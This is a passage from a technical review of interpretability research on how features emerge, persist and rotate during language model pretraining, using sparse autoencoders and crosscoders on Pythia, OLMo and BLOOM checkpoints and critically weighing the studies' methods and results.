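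The study also covers only common features, because a feature had to fire on at least 0.5% of positions to count as active. A dictionary for Pythia-160M has 49,152 entries, 64 for each of the model's 768 dimensions. Only 32 entries fire at each position, so the average entry fires on less than 0.1% of positions. No layer had as many as 1,100 active entries at any checkpoint.

### Persistent carriers

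A persistent carrier is a feature whose chain of matches is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Stecher and colleagues found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. One carrier, at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, fires on qualifying words at the start of a sentence, such as "Although", "Despite" and "However". Others respond to legal boilerplate, nouns about causes, or fragments of unusual characters. The number of carriers changed by at most 12% with other random initialisations, but a similar count does not show that the same features recurred.

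In the smaller model, 73% of the carriers existed by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, as did 59% in the larger one. About a third of these were weakly active before training.

Some of this follows from the definition. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 can be present at only three of the checkpoints, so every carrier must exist by step 40,000, or 28% of training. Stecher and colleagues also tried stricter definitions on the smaller model and took the results as further support. Requiring a feature to be present at five checkpoints left 43 carriers, 86% of which existed by step 1,000. Requiring all six left 37, all of which had to exist by step 1,000 because that is one of the six checkpoints. The 73% under the original definition is more informative, since a carrier could have first appeared at step 10,000 or 40,000, and 14 of the 51 did.

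The seven checkpoints show only roughly when a carrier formed. One that exists by step 1,000 could have formed at step 50 or step 900, and Pythia's ten public checkpoints from steps 1 to 512 could narrow this down. The gaps between checkpoints also affect the finding that features appear, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. A feature that appears at step 15,000 and disappears by step 35,000 is missing from all seven checkpoints, so the later rate is probably too low.

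The early rate may be too high, because dictionaries for untrained models are hard to reproduce. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs from many random seeds on the language model GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in nearly every run. When the researchers repeated this on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features reappeared that consistently. Many features from step 0 might therefore have no match at step 1,000 for reasons unrelated to training.

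### Firing patterns settle before directions

For each carrier, Stecher and colleagues measured two kinds of change between successive checkpoints: 1 minus the correlation between the firing patterns, and 1 minus the cosine between the decoder directions. By step 1,000, the change in firing patterns was within 5% of its level at the end of training, and the patterns were already close to final. The decoder directions were still nearly random relative to their final values and aligned with them gradually over the rest of training.

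Xu and colleagues saw similar drift in their chain of SAEs, where a decoder could lag because it inherited old weights. Here the dictionaries are trained separately, so such a lag cannot explain the drift.

The way carriers were chosen still exaggerates the contrast. Features had to keep a similar firing pattern to become carriers, whether or not their directions changed. Features chosen for stability on one measure will usually look more stable on that measure than on another. One could check this by choosing features whose directions stay similar and measuring how much their firing patterns change.

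Selection may also have affected the directions. Stecher and colleagues use the word "scaffold" for the carriers and the features that fire on subsets of their tokens. An appendix caption lists a "monotonically sharpening decoder" among the scaffold criteria, but the full definition of a carrier omits it. If carriers were selected on this criterion, the gradual alignment of their directions is partly a result of the selection.

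The small amount of SAE training is another reason for caution. The standard budget was 128,000 tokens per SAE, while *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark, uses 500 million. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how smaller budgets affect the features. They trained SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and compared the features of each with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, matching them once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction.

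| SAE training tokens | Both matchings choose the same counterpart | Both cosines are also at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 47% | 1.7% |
| 25 million | 65% | 8.4% |
| 50 million | 69% | 14.9% |

The language model was the same throughout, so too little SAE training can by itself produce features that have recognisable counterparts but poorly aligned directions. Stecher and colleagues found a similar pattern with a training budget 39 times smaller than the smallest one in the table. But they used the same budget at every checkpoint, which should reduce alignment about equally at each one. The small budget could therefore make all the cosines too low, but it wouldn't explain why they rise as the language model trains.

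### The transplant test

Stecher and colleagues also tested whether the change in direction matters to the model's predictions. When they put the carriers' step-1,000 directions back into the final dictionaries, prediction error rose by 0.96 nats (the unit of the model's training loss) in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M. Removing the carriers completely raised it less, by 0.90 and 0.52 nats. An increase of 0.96 nats means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls, on a geometric average, to 38% of its earlier value.

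It may seem odd that an early direction does more harm than no direction, but simple geometry explains it. Suppose a feature is active at strength *f*, and its decoder directions have length one. Removing the feature leaves an error of length *f* in the reconstruction. Replacing its final direction **d**_T with an earlier direction **d**ₜ leaves an error of length

$$\|f\mathbf{d}_t - f\mathbf{d}_T\| = f\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(\mathbf{d}_t, \mathbf{d}_T)}$$

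The two errors are equally long when the cosine is 0.5. Below that, using the early direction makes the reconstruction worse than leaving the feature out, and if the two directions are perpendicular, the error is 41% longer. If the step-1,000 directions were close to random relative to the final ones, one would therefore expect a transplant to do slightly more damage than removal.

The test does not show why the directions differ, because it lacks a baseline in which the transplanted directions come from a second dictionary for the final checkpoint. Separately trained dictionaries can differ even when the model is the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs trained on the same part of Pythia-160M, differing only in random seed, shared 42% of their features.

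Most of the increase in loss from removing carriers also comes from a small, unusual subset. Pythia's tokenizer splits some characters into several bytes, so some tokens hold only part of a character and have no readable meaning alone. Stecher and colleagues used a language model to label each carrier in Pythia-160M. It could label 32 confidently but not the other 19, which respond mainly to pieces of characters and similar fragments. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 2.55), while removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17).

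Stecher and colleagues argue that the scaffold result holds even without the byte-boundary features. The readable carriers persist, but there is almost no evidence that the model's predictions depend on them as a group. The drop in performance after the transplant may also come mostly from the byte-boundary features, in which case we can learn little from it about directions that represent words or ideas.

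Removing a feature can also cause damage that has more to do with the dictionary than the model. One direction dominates the variance in Pythia's residual stream. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that this direction accounts for 93% of the variance in the middle of Pythia-160M and traces it to a few huge activations. An SAE that keeps a fixed number of features can rebuild this direction from several features that each point partly elsewhere, as long as the unwanted parts cancel. Removing one of these features leaves some of the unwanted parts uncancelled. In four models, including Pythia-160M, the lost cancellation accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the most important features.

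Delisle and Tan also found that only 9% of the 50 most important features in Pythia-160M recurred in a dictionary trained with another seed. They compared decoder directions, so features with matching firing patterns could still count as different. Stecher and colleagues measured very large activations in the layers they studied. At layer 8 of Pythia-160M at step 40,000, the largest single value was 655, while the average length of an activation vector was 56. Some carriers could therefore be features that rebuild the dominant direction, which would explain why removing them has a large effect and why their decoder directions change. Measuring each carrier's alignment with the dominant direction would test this.

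Other comparisons gave mixed evidence of the carriers' importance. Removing all of them from Pythia-160M did about 91 times as much damage as removing an equal number of features outside the scaffold. But removing carriers one at a time showed no consistent difference in damage per firing between those with many features beneath them in the scaffold and those with few.

Stecher and colleagues also compared early scaffold features in Pythia-410M with an equal number of specialised features from the end of training. At layers 4 and 17, removing the early features changed the residual stream more than six times as much as removing the late ones. At layer 23 the effects were nearly equal, and at layer 11 the early features had less than half the effect. Early features are therefore not reliably more important than those that form late.

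### Broad features last longer

Few features settle early. Among features that first appeared at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43% of the quarter with the broadest firing patterns lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. The figures for Pythia-410M were 38% and 0.4%. Breadth here means the entropy of a feature's firing pattern, which is higher when the feature fires in more places.

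Stecher and colleagues suggest that training favors features that fire in many contexts, because these features get a learning signal from all of those contexts and are less likely to become inactive. Training then adjusts the features' directions while their firing patterns stay much the same. This explanation is plausible, but they describe the evidence as correlational.

The fresh dictionaries may also have missed narrow features that the model still represented. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, which were all trained on the same model and text, features that reappeared in almost every run fired on an average of 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for features that almost never reappeared. Broad features would therefore appear to last longer than narrow ones even if the language model stopped changing, but we can't tell from this how much of the gap between 43% and 0.6%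 the effect could explain.

Keeping only the 32 strongest features adds more variation, because whether a feature fires depends on how strongly the others respond. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied public SAEs of this type for small Pythia models. Setting one active feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A small change in the activations can switch features near the cutoff on or off, so a weakly firing feature could fail the matching test.

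The survival rates also suggest that surviving was not enough to make a feature a carrier. Pythia-160M had 3,198 active features at step 1,000. Even if only half were new, a 43% survival rate in the broadest quarter would leave about 170 features, more than three times the total number of carriers. In Stecher and colleagues' caption, one criterion for carriers is having many features beneath them in the scaffold, which would favour broad features by design.

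This makes the result of their prediction test less surprising. They trained a classifier to identify future carriers from firing patterns at step 1,000, and breadth was the most useful property. Given one future carrier and one other feature, the classifier ranked the carrier higher 80% of the time in Pythia-160M and 83% in Pythia-410M. But carriers are so rare that the 37 highest-ranked features in Pythia-160M included only 4 of its 37 carriers. Early firing patterns therefore contain some information about which features will last, but far too little to identify them individually.

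### Fewer carriers in higher layers

In Pythia-160M, the number of carriers falls steadily from the lowest layer studied to the highest.

| Layer | Carriers | Carriers present at step 1,000 | Active features at step 80,000 | Active features at step 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 22 | 820 | 916 |
| 5 | 16 | 11 | 952 | 772 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 731 | 568 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 612 | 39 |

Lower layers have more lasting features, or carriers, but there is little evidence that these form sooner. The number of carriers does not show when a layer settles, so it cannot establish bottom-up convergence. The share of carriers that already existed at step 1,000 is a better guide, and it hardly changes with depth: 76% at layer 2, 69% at layer 5 and 67% at layer 8. Layer 8 has only six carriers, and if one more of them had existed by then, that layer would have had the highest share.

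The zero at layer 11 has a separate cause. The layer changed abruptly between steps 80,000 and 120,000 (56% to 84% of the way through training). Almost all its features disappeared, and the few that remained fired on every token. The average length of its activation vectors rose from 62 to 99, while the largest single value fell from 108 to 15. The effective rank of its activations fell from 84 to 28, and then to 13 by the end of training.

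Training the SAE on ten times as many tokens did not bring the features back. The final dictionary had 38 active features instead of 37. The changes in vector length and effective rank were measured directly on the model's activations, so the SAE cannot have caused them. However, the SAE became so poor at representing this layer that replacing the layer's activations with its reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more than replacing them with their average.

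An earlier paper, *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), reported the same event without using SAEs. It measured the average cosine between activation vectors in the last layer of each Pythia model. Late in training, the vectors suddenly came to point in similar directions in models with 160 million parameters or fewer, but not in larger models.

The two studies disagree about whether the model got worse. Stecher and colleagues report that loss on held-out text fell steadily throughout the collapse, and conclude that ordinary performance measures cannot detect it. Godey and colleagues find that the loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters rose late in training, even on text from the Pile. Pythia-160M's score on a set of science questions also fell, from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the final one. Stecher and colleagues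 had few checkpoints for detecting a rise in loss, and the later ones were 23,000 to 40,000 steps apart.

Small size alone does not seem to cause the collapse. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compares two models with 14 million parameters trained under the same conditions. The one with Pythia's design got worse late in training as its effective rank dropped abruptly, but neither happened to the one with OLMo's design. The paper suggests that Pythia's parallel attention and MLP may contribute. Low rank is not enough to explain the loss of features either. Layer 11 of Pythia-410M ended with an effective rank of only 6, yet its SAE still worked and it contained carriers.

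The collapse also inflates one of the main results about the scaffold. Stecher and colleagues report that the scaffold's share of active features in Pythia-160M grew from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. Much of that growth came between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when the share rose from 45% to 62%. Over those steps, the number of scaffold features rose only from 1,396 to 1,415, while the total number of active features fell from 3,115 to 2,295, mainly because layer 11 lost most of its features. In Pythia-410M, where the top layer did not collapse, the share still rose from 23% to 53%.

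The layers of Pythia-410M do not follow the smaller model's order. Layer 17 was the layer where no feature from step 1,000 became a carrier, and the top layer kept about 580 active features throughout. Effective rank does not show the layers settling from the bottom up either. Between step 40,000 and the end of training, it fell by 27% at layer 4 and by about three quarters at layers 11 and 17, but rose by 4% at the top layer.

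## Following features with one dictionary shared across checkpoints

Stecher and colleagues had to match features between dictionaries after training them. A crosscoder avoids this step because it is one dictionary for several checkpoints, and each feature keeps the same index in all of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to follow features from layer to layer and to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) then applied it to pretraining checkpoints. Later, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to a model's weights instead of its activations.

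### How a crosscoder works

At each token position *s*, a crosscoder reads the activation vectors of all the checkpoints. Each checkpoint *t* has its own encoder weights, and the crosscoder adds up their results to get a single activation for feature *i*:

$$f_i(s) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \mathbf{w}_i^t \cdot \mathbf{x}^t(s) + c_i\Big)$$

The function σ sets weak activations to zero. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's vector from the shared activations:

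$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^t(s) = \mathbf{b}^t + \sum_i f_i(s)\,\mathbf{d}_i^t$$

In its original form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_t \big\|\mathbf{x}^t(s) - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^t(s)\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i f_i(s)\,\big\|\mathbf{d}_i^t\big\|$$

In a shared dictionary, the norm (length) of a feature's decoder vector can differ between checkpoints. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations at step 512, a long decoder vector there increases both the error and the penalty, so training the dictionary shrinks it towards zero. The norm therefore shows roughly when a feature appeared. The cosine between its decoder vectors at two checkpoints shows how far it has rotated.

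These cosines are better evidence of drift than those from separate SAEs. Once the feature activations are fixed, finding the best decoder for a checkpoint is close to an ordinary linear regression, which normally has one solution. Two decoders in the same crosscoder should therefore differ mainly because the models differ. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it came from, and almost all the shared features had closely aligned decoders, though a few thousand out of a million did not. This is a partial check on the method, which evidently doesn't create drift wherever it is applied.

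The disadvantage is that every checkpoint gets the same firing pattern by construction. For the invented legal feature described earlier, if the crosscoder adopts the feature's final firing pattern and we ignore the penalty, the best decoder norm at a checkpoint is the covariance between the model's own firing pattern there and the final pattern, divided by the variance of the final pattern.

| | Step 512 | Step 10,000 | Step 143,000 |
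|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's own firing pattern with the final one | 0.07 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Correlation according to the crosscoder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decoder norm | 0.04 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Cosine with final direction | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |

At step 512 the model's feature fires mostly on "river", but the crosscoder lists court words for it at all three checkpoints and gives it a tiny norm at the first. The crosscoder assigns the response to "river" to another dictionary entry or leaves it in the reconstruction error. It therefore shows a change in what the feature responds to as a change in strength, although the feature's rotation is still visible.

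### When features emerge in Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, both near the middle of their models. They used 32 checkpoints, including all 20 public ones from before step 10,000. The largest dictionary for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features, and the one for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed the activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone.

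Most features follow one of two patterns. Initialization features exist in the untrained model, weaken suddenly and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Emergent features begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later steps. The figure of 1,000 is approximate because Pythia has few public checkpoints around that step.

Ge and colleagues count a feature as present when its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, and report that most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 19 of the 32 checkpoints, or 59%, come from step 3,000 or later. If the 60% refers to all 32 checkpoints, most emergent features must have passed the threshold by step 2,000, which is 1.4% of training.

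The loss falls fastest before these features form. Ge and colleagues found that during this period the model was learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Most features emerged only after the loss approached the lowest value that those statistics alone allow.

The two patterns also appeared in two other training runs of Pythia-160M and in Stanford's GPT-2 replication, as well as when the crosscoder used different text or half as many checkpoints. The GPT-2 result shows one weakness of dating features by norm. Because Ge and colleagues rescale each checkpoint's activations to the same average size, GPT-2's very large position signals at the start of training make its initialization features look weak until later.

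Smaller crosscoders trained on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M give some evidence about the order in which layers converge. In layers 0 and 1, most features existed from initialization, which suggests that the lowest layers start closer to their final state. Most of the middle layers showed the same pattern as layer 6, with no obvious delay from one to the next. The comparison used plots of only 50 random features per layer, so it could easily miss a short delay.

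### Rotation before and after emergence

For emergent features, the decoder vectors from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those from after it. The vectors then rotated more slowly and at the end of training still clearly resembled those from just after step 1,000.

The sudden turn is weaker evidence of drift than the slow rotation that follows, because it happens just as the features emerge. Before then, their decoder vectors are short, and the direction of a very short vector may be mostly noise. Ge and colleagues also initialized each feature's decoder vectors in the same direction at every checkpoint, so any remaining effect of that initialization would make the drift look smaller.

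*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives a rough idea of how far representations move later in training, without using a crosscoder. It applied a dictionary trained at step 3,000 of a Pythia-70M run to activations from step 143,000, both at layer 3. A dictionary trained and tested at the same checkpoint had an explained variance of 0.91. The transferred dictionary had −0.86, worse than predicting the average activation every time, but a single rotation of the whole space raised this to 0.73.

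The paper measures the rotation matrix *R* by its distance from the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every direction unchanged. The distance was 16.81, and in *D* = 512 dimensions it converts to an average cosine between a direction and its rotated version:

$$1 - \frac{\|R - I\|_F^2}{2D} = 1 - \frac{16.81^2}{1024} \approx 0.72$$

The features turn by about 44 degrees after step 3,000, and a single rotation shared by all of them accounts for this. The remaining gap between 0.73 and 0.91 must have another cause, such as features moving relative to one another or new features forming.

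### Which features arrive late

Some kinds of feature form much later than step 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to find three well-known types. Previous-token features, which respond to the token before the current one, emerged at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features fire when a token recurs and help predict what followed it last time. Context-sensitive features stay active through long stretches of a particular kind of text. The last two types mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or 7% to 70% of the way through training.

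More complex features tend to arrive later, but the tendency is modest. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme across varied contexts). The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the step at which a feature peaked, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

These results are compatible with the early firing patterns that Stecher and colleagues found, partly because an induction feature that formed at step 60,000 would have been too late to count as a persistent carrier. Those patterns don't show that a model has acquired every kind of feature it will eventually have by 1% of training.

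### From features to behaviour

Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model predicts. One task used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers" and not with "desk". They paired each sentence *x* with a version *x̃* in which they had swapped singular and plural, and estimated each feature's contribution as

$$\mathrm{attr}_i^t = \big[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

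where *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one at checkpoint *t*. In practice they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two versions.

Features for plural nouns contributed first. Features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" contributed later, and the largest contributor was a different feature at different times. Removing a few dozen of the top features destroyed the model's performance, while keeping only those largely restored it. Random features had far less effect. In a harder task, in which the model must identify who received a drink, removing the top features also greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those did not restore it.

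### Grammar in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

Bayazit and colleagues used fewer checkpoints and concentrated on subject–verb agreement. They studied Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. OLMo was trained for much longer than Pythia, and BLOOM was trained on many languages. They looked for checkpoints where accuracy or middle-layer activations changed sharply, then trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of them.

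For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm shows where a feature is stronger:

$$\mathrm{RelDec}_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{2}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{1}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^{2}\|}$$

The first measure is near 0 for a feature found only at the first checkpoint, near 1 for one found only at the second, and 0.5 for one that is equally strong at both. A strong feature may still be irrelevant to grammar, so Bayazit and colleagues also estimated each feature's indirect effect (IE), which is how much setting the feature to zero would raise the log-probability of the wrong verb relative to that of the correct verb. Their second measure, RelIE, replaces each norm in the formula with the absolute size of the indirect effect. With three checkpoints, RelIE gives each checkpoint's share of the total.

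The table lists some of the features Bayazit and colleagues labelled by hand. The column headings refer to the order of the checkpoints, and the first column gives the number of tokens the model had seen at each.

| Model | Feature fires on | Share, first | Share, second | Share, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (1, 4 and 286 billion) | Word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Pythia | The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
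| Pythia | Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Pythia | Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Pythia | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| OLMo (4, 33 and 3,048 billion) | Plural nouns after words like "most" | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| OLMo | Regular plural nouns, feature 675 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo | Regular plural nouns, feature 10692 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo | Plural countable objects | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
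| BLOOM (6, 55 and 341 billion) | Main verbs in English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| BLOOM | Relative pronouns in five languages | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| BLOOM | Proper names | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

Early in Pythia's training, agreement relied heavily on features for particular words and word endings. Broader grammatical categories became important later. Accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. This fits the emergence that Ge and colleagues saw around step 1,000. Features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs gained most of their influence after accuracy had levelled off. Pythia's triplet has no checkpoint between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, so that gain could have come at almost any point in the last 98% of training.

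In BLOOM, some features that served one language were replaced by features that served several. By the end of training, the ten most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped more than before. The features for Hindi stayed mostly separate, perhaps because Hindi has more complex agreement rules or made up only about 2% of the training text.

To check RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues removed the top ten features for each task one at a time and compared the damage at the two checkpoints. Averaged over tasks and pairs of checkpoints, the ratio of the damage had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with RelIE in both Pythia and OLMo. For the relative decoder norm, the correlation was 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. RelIE had an advantage because it estimates the effect of removal, so the result is more useful as a warning about norms. For one task and the earliest pair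 of Pythia checkpoints, the norm's correlation was only 0.32, so a feature can have a large norm well before or after it matters to the model's grammar.

The crosscoders also missed more of the model at later checkpoints. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions, loss rose by 0.03 at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The dictionary may therefore have left out some late features.

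### Features that only seem to be replaced

In the table, OLMo has one feature for regular plural nouns at 4 billion tokens and another at 33 billion. The model may have replaced one with the other, or the crosscoder may have given two indices to a single feature.

The penalty does not discourage splitting a feature into two entries, one for each checkpoint. If one entry represents the feature at both checkpoints, the penalty is *f*(‖**d**¹‖ + ‖**d**²‖). If two entries each represent it at one checkpoint, the penalty is *f*‖**d**¹‖ + *f*‖**d**²‖, which is the same. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, but it is also a sum over checkpoints and has the same property. They argue that splitting a feature would waste space in the dictionary, which is a good reason to expect little splitting in a small dictionary but a weaker reason in a large one.

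Ge and colleagues did find some splitting. Three features in the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder all fired on long passages of repeated text, but each existed during a different part of training. Larger dictionaries divided this concept among more features, although almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. They describe these cases as rare and suggest that the firing pattern had changed slightly each time. These features contribute to the induction task, so the late dates for induction features in Pythia-6.9B could partly reflect refinements of existing features. The splits mostly affected features that fire often. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, likewise found that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things.

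A norm near zero can also wrongly suggest that a feature is absent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the language model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using the same kind of penalty as Bayazit and colleagues. The crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model. Either the penalty had shrunk a weak decoder vector to zero, or other dictionary entries had represented the same information. Keeping only the strongest features in each batch, instead of penalising the norms, largely solved the problem.

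Minder and colleagues detected the false cases by multiplying a feature's chat-model direction by the best-fitting constant and checking how well the result explained the base model's activations. This works less well for pretraining checkpoints. If a feature's direction has turned by 90 degrees since step 512, its final direction will explain nothing at step 512, even if the feature was already there.

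### Testing the shared firing pattern

Ge and colleagues ran a control that does not depend on direction. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether a crosscoder feature was active. The probe's error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the feature's decoder norm. So when the norm is high, the checkpoint by itself usually contains more of the information needed to reproduce the feature's shared firing pattern.

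The probe is still scored against the shared firing pattern. If a feature fired on rivers at step 512 and on courts at the end, the probe would do badly at step 512, just as it would if the feature did not exist yet. The control supports using norms to date a firing pattern, but it can't show whether the feature had a different meaning earlier in training.

In Ge and colleagues' crosscoders, a feature can fire on more tokens as its decoder norm grows, but it can't move from one set of tokens to another. A feature is active at a checkpoint only if its shared input, multiplied by its decoder norm there, exceeds a threshold. With the starting threshold of 0.1, the input must exceed 0.1 when the norm is 1, and 2 when the norm is 0.05. Detecting a move to different tokens requires a separate firing pattern for each checkpoint, and therefore some way to match features afterwards.

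## The output matrix: information present before the model can express it

Crosscoders trained on activations track what a model computes internally. Many timelines of training instead rely on the model's predictions, which all pass through the readout, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each token. The readout starts from random weights and is trained with the rest of the model. *Learning to Read Out* (He et al.) tracks the readout through training and tests whether a model's hidden states can contain information that its predictions do not yet show.

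### One hidden state, two answers

The readout has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The score for token *v*, called its logit, is the dot product of its row **w**ᵥ with the hidden state **h**. Between two checkpoints, the logit changes by

$$\Delta \ell_v = \Delta\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}_v + \mathbf{h}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{w}_v + \Delta\mathbf{h}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{w}_v$$

The first term is the effect of changing the hidden state while keeping the old readout. The second is the effect of changing the readout while keeping the old hidden state, and the third appears only when both change. The logits alone give only the sum of the three terms.

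He and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". At step 1,000, Pythia-1B prefers "is" as the next word. When the final checkpoint's readout decodes the same hidden state, the preferred word is "are".

The choice between "are" and "is" depends on the output matrix only through the difference between their two rows. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose this difference is (−1, 1) early in training and (1, 0) at the end, while the hidden state moves from (2, 1) to (3, 1). The margin in favour of "are" rises from −1 to 3. Of this increase of 4, the change in the hidden state contributes −1, the change in the readout contributes 3, and the interaction between them contributes 2. If the readout had stayed the same, the change in the hidden state would have made the answer worse, lowering the margin to −2.

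He et al. call information available if a linear probe can recover it from the hidden state, and natively expressed if the readout at the same checkpoint scores the right answer above the wrong one. Native expression is a narrow test. Pythia-1B's readout turns 2,048 numbers into 50,304 logits, and if every direction of the hidden state affects at least one logit, one can recover the hidden state exactly from the full list of logits. Unexpressed information is therefore still in the logits, but it does not raise the right token's score above the wrong one's.

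### When the readout changes most

To follow the readout itself, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its rows. It works like the crosscoders on activations, except that each example is a vocabulary token instead of a position in a text. A feature is a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. Fitting the crosscoder requires only the saved weights. The team used 32 checkpoints from each of four models (Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B), and the crosscoders explained 81% to 92% of the variance in the rows.

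They then looked for the period in which the readout changed in several ways at once. Between neighbouring checkpoints, they measured the change in decoder norms, the change in how often features were active, the rotation of decoder directions, the movement towards final directions, the turnover among the strongest features, and the number of features reaching their peak. They added up each measure over a window of training and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 across windows. The reorganization score is the geometric mean of the results:

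$$S = \big(c_1\,c_2\,c_3\,c_4\,c_5\,c_6\big)^{1/6}$$

If any one measure is at its minimum, the score is zero, however high the other five are.

To test significance, they shifted each of the six measures in time by a different random amount, which preserves each measure's ups and downs but breaks any alignment between the measures. They did this 200 times, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. They also redrew the features at random 400 times and counted how often the same window ranked first.

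| Model | Selected window (steps) | *p* | Redraws selecting the same window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 512 to 1,600 | 0.005 | 370 of 400 |
| Pythia-1B | 512 to 1,600 | 0.005 | 283 of 400 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 512 to 1,600 | 0.04 | 222 of 400 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9,000 to 28,000 | 0.12 | 399 of 400 |

The Pythia window covers 0.4% to 1.1% of training and also appeared in 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries that He and colleagues fitted with different seeds and settings. In OLMo-2 the window covers 1% to 3% of the main pretraining stage, but the measures could easily have coincided by chance (*p* = 0.12). The result for Pythia-6.9B is less secure than its *p*-value alone would indicate, since 134 of the 400 redraws selected steps 9,000 to 28,000 instead.

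The edges of the window are approximate. Every candidate window starts at a checkpoint and spans a factor of about 3.2 in training steps. Only two of the 32 checkpoints, steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside the selected window. Simpler measures of movement that need no dictionary peaked slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512. The team also checked that the dictionary could reconstruct checkpoints left out of its training, but the earliest of those was step 10,000, well after the window.

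Word categories become decodable from the rows at about the same time. He et al. trained probes to pick out the tokens in 35 categories from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words under headings such as animals. In Pythia-160M, all 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000, and 33 of them had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. When they kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" from appearing in both the training and test sets, 34 categories were still decodable by step 1,000.

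Other measures give later dates. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compared distances between word vectors in Pythia-12B with human ratings of word similarity. The match was close to its final level within 10,000 steps, or 7% of training, and the match with grammatical categories peaked at about 15% of training. These dates are compatible with the WordNet result, because a category can become decodable long before the vectors reach their best arrangement. The vectors also kept moving well after the match levelled off.

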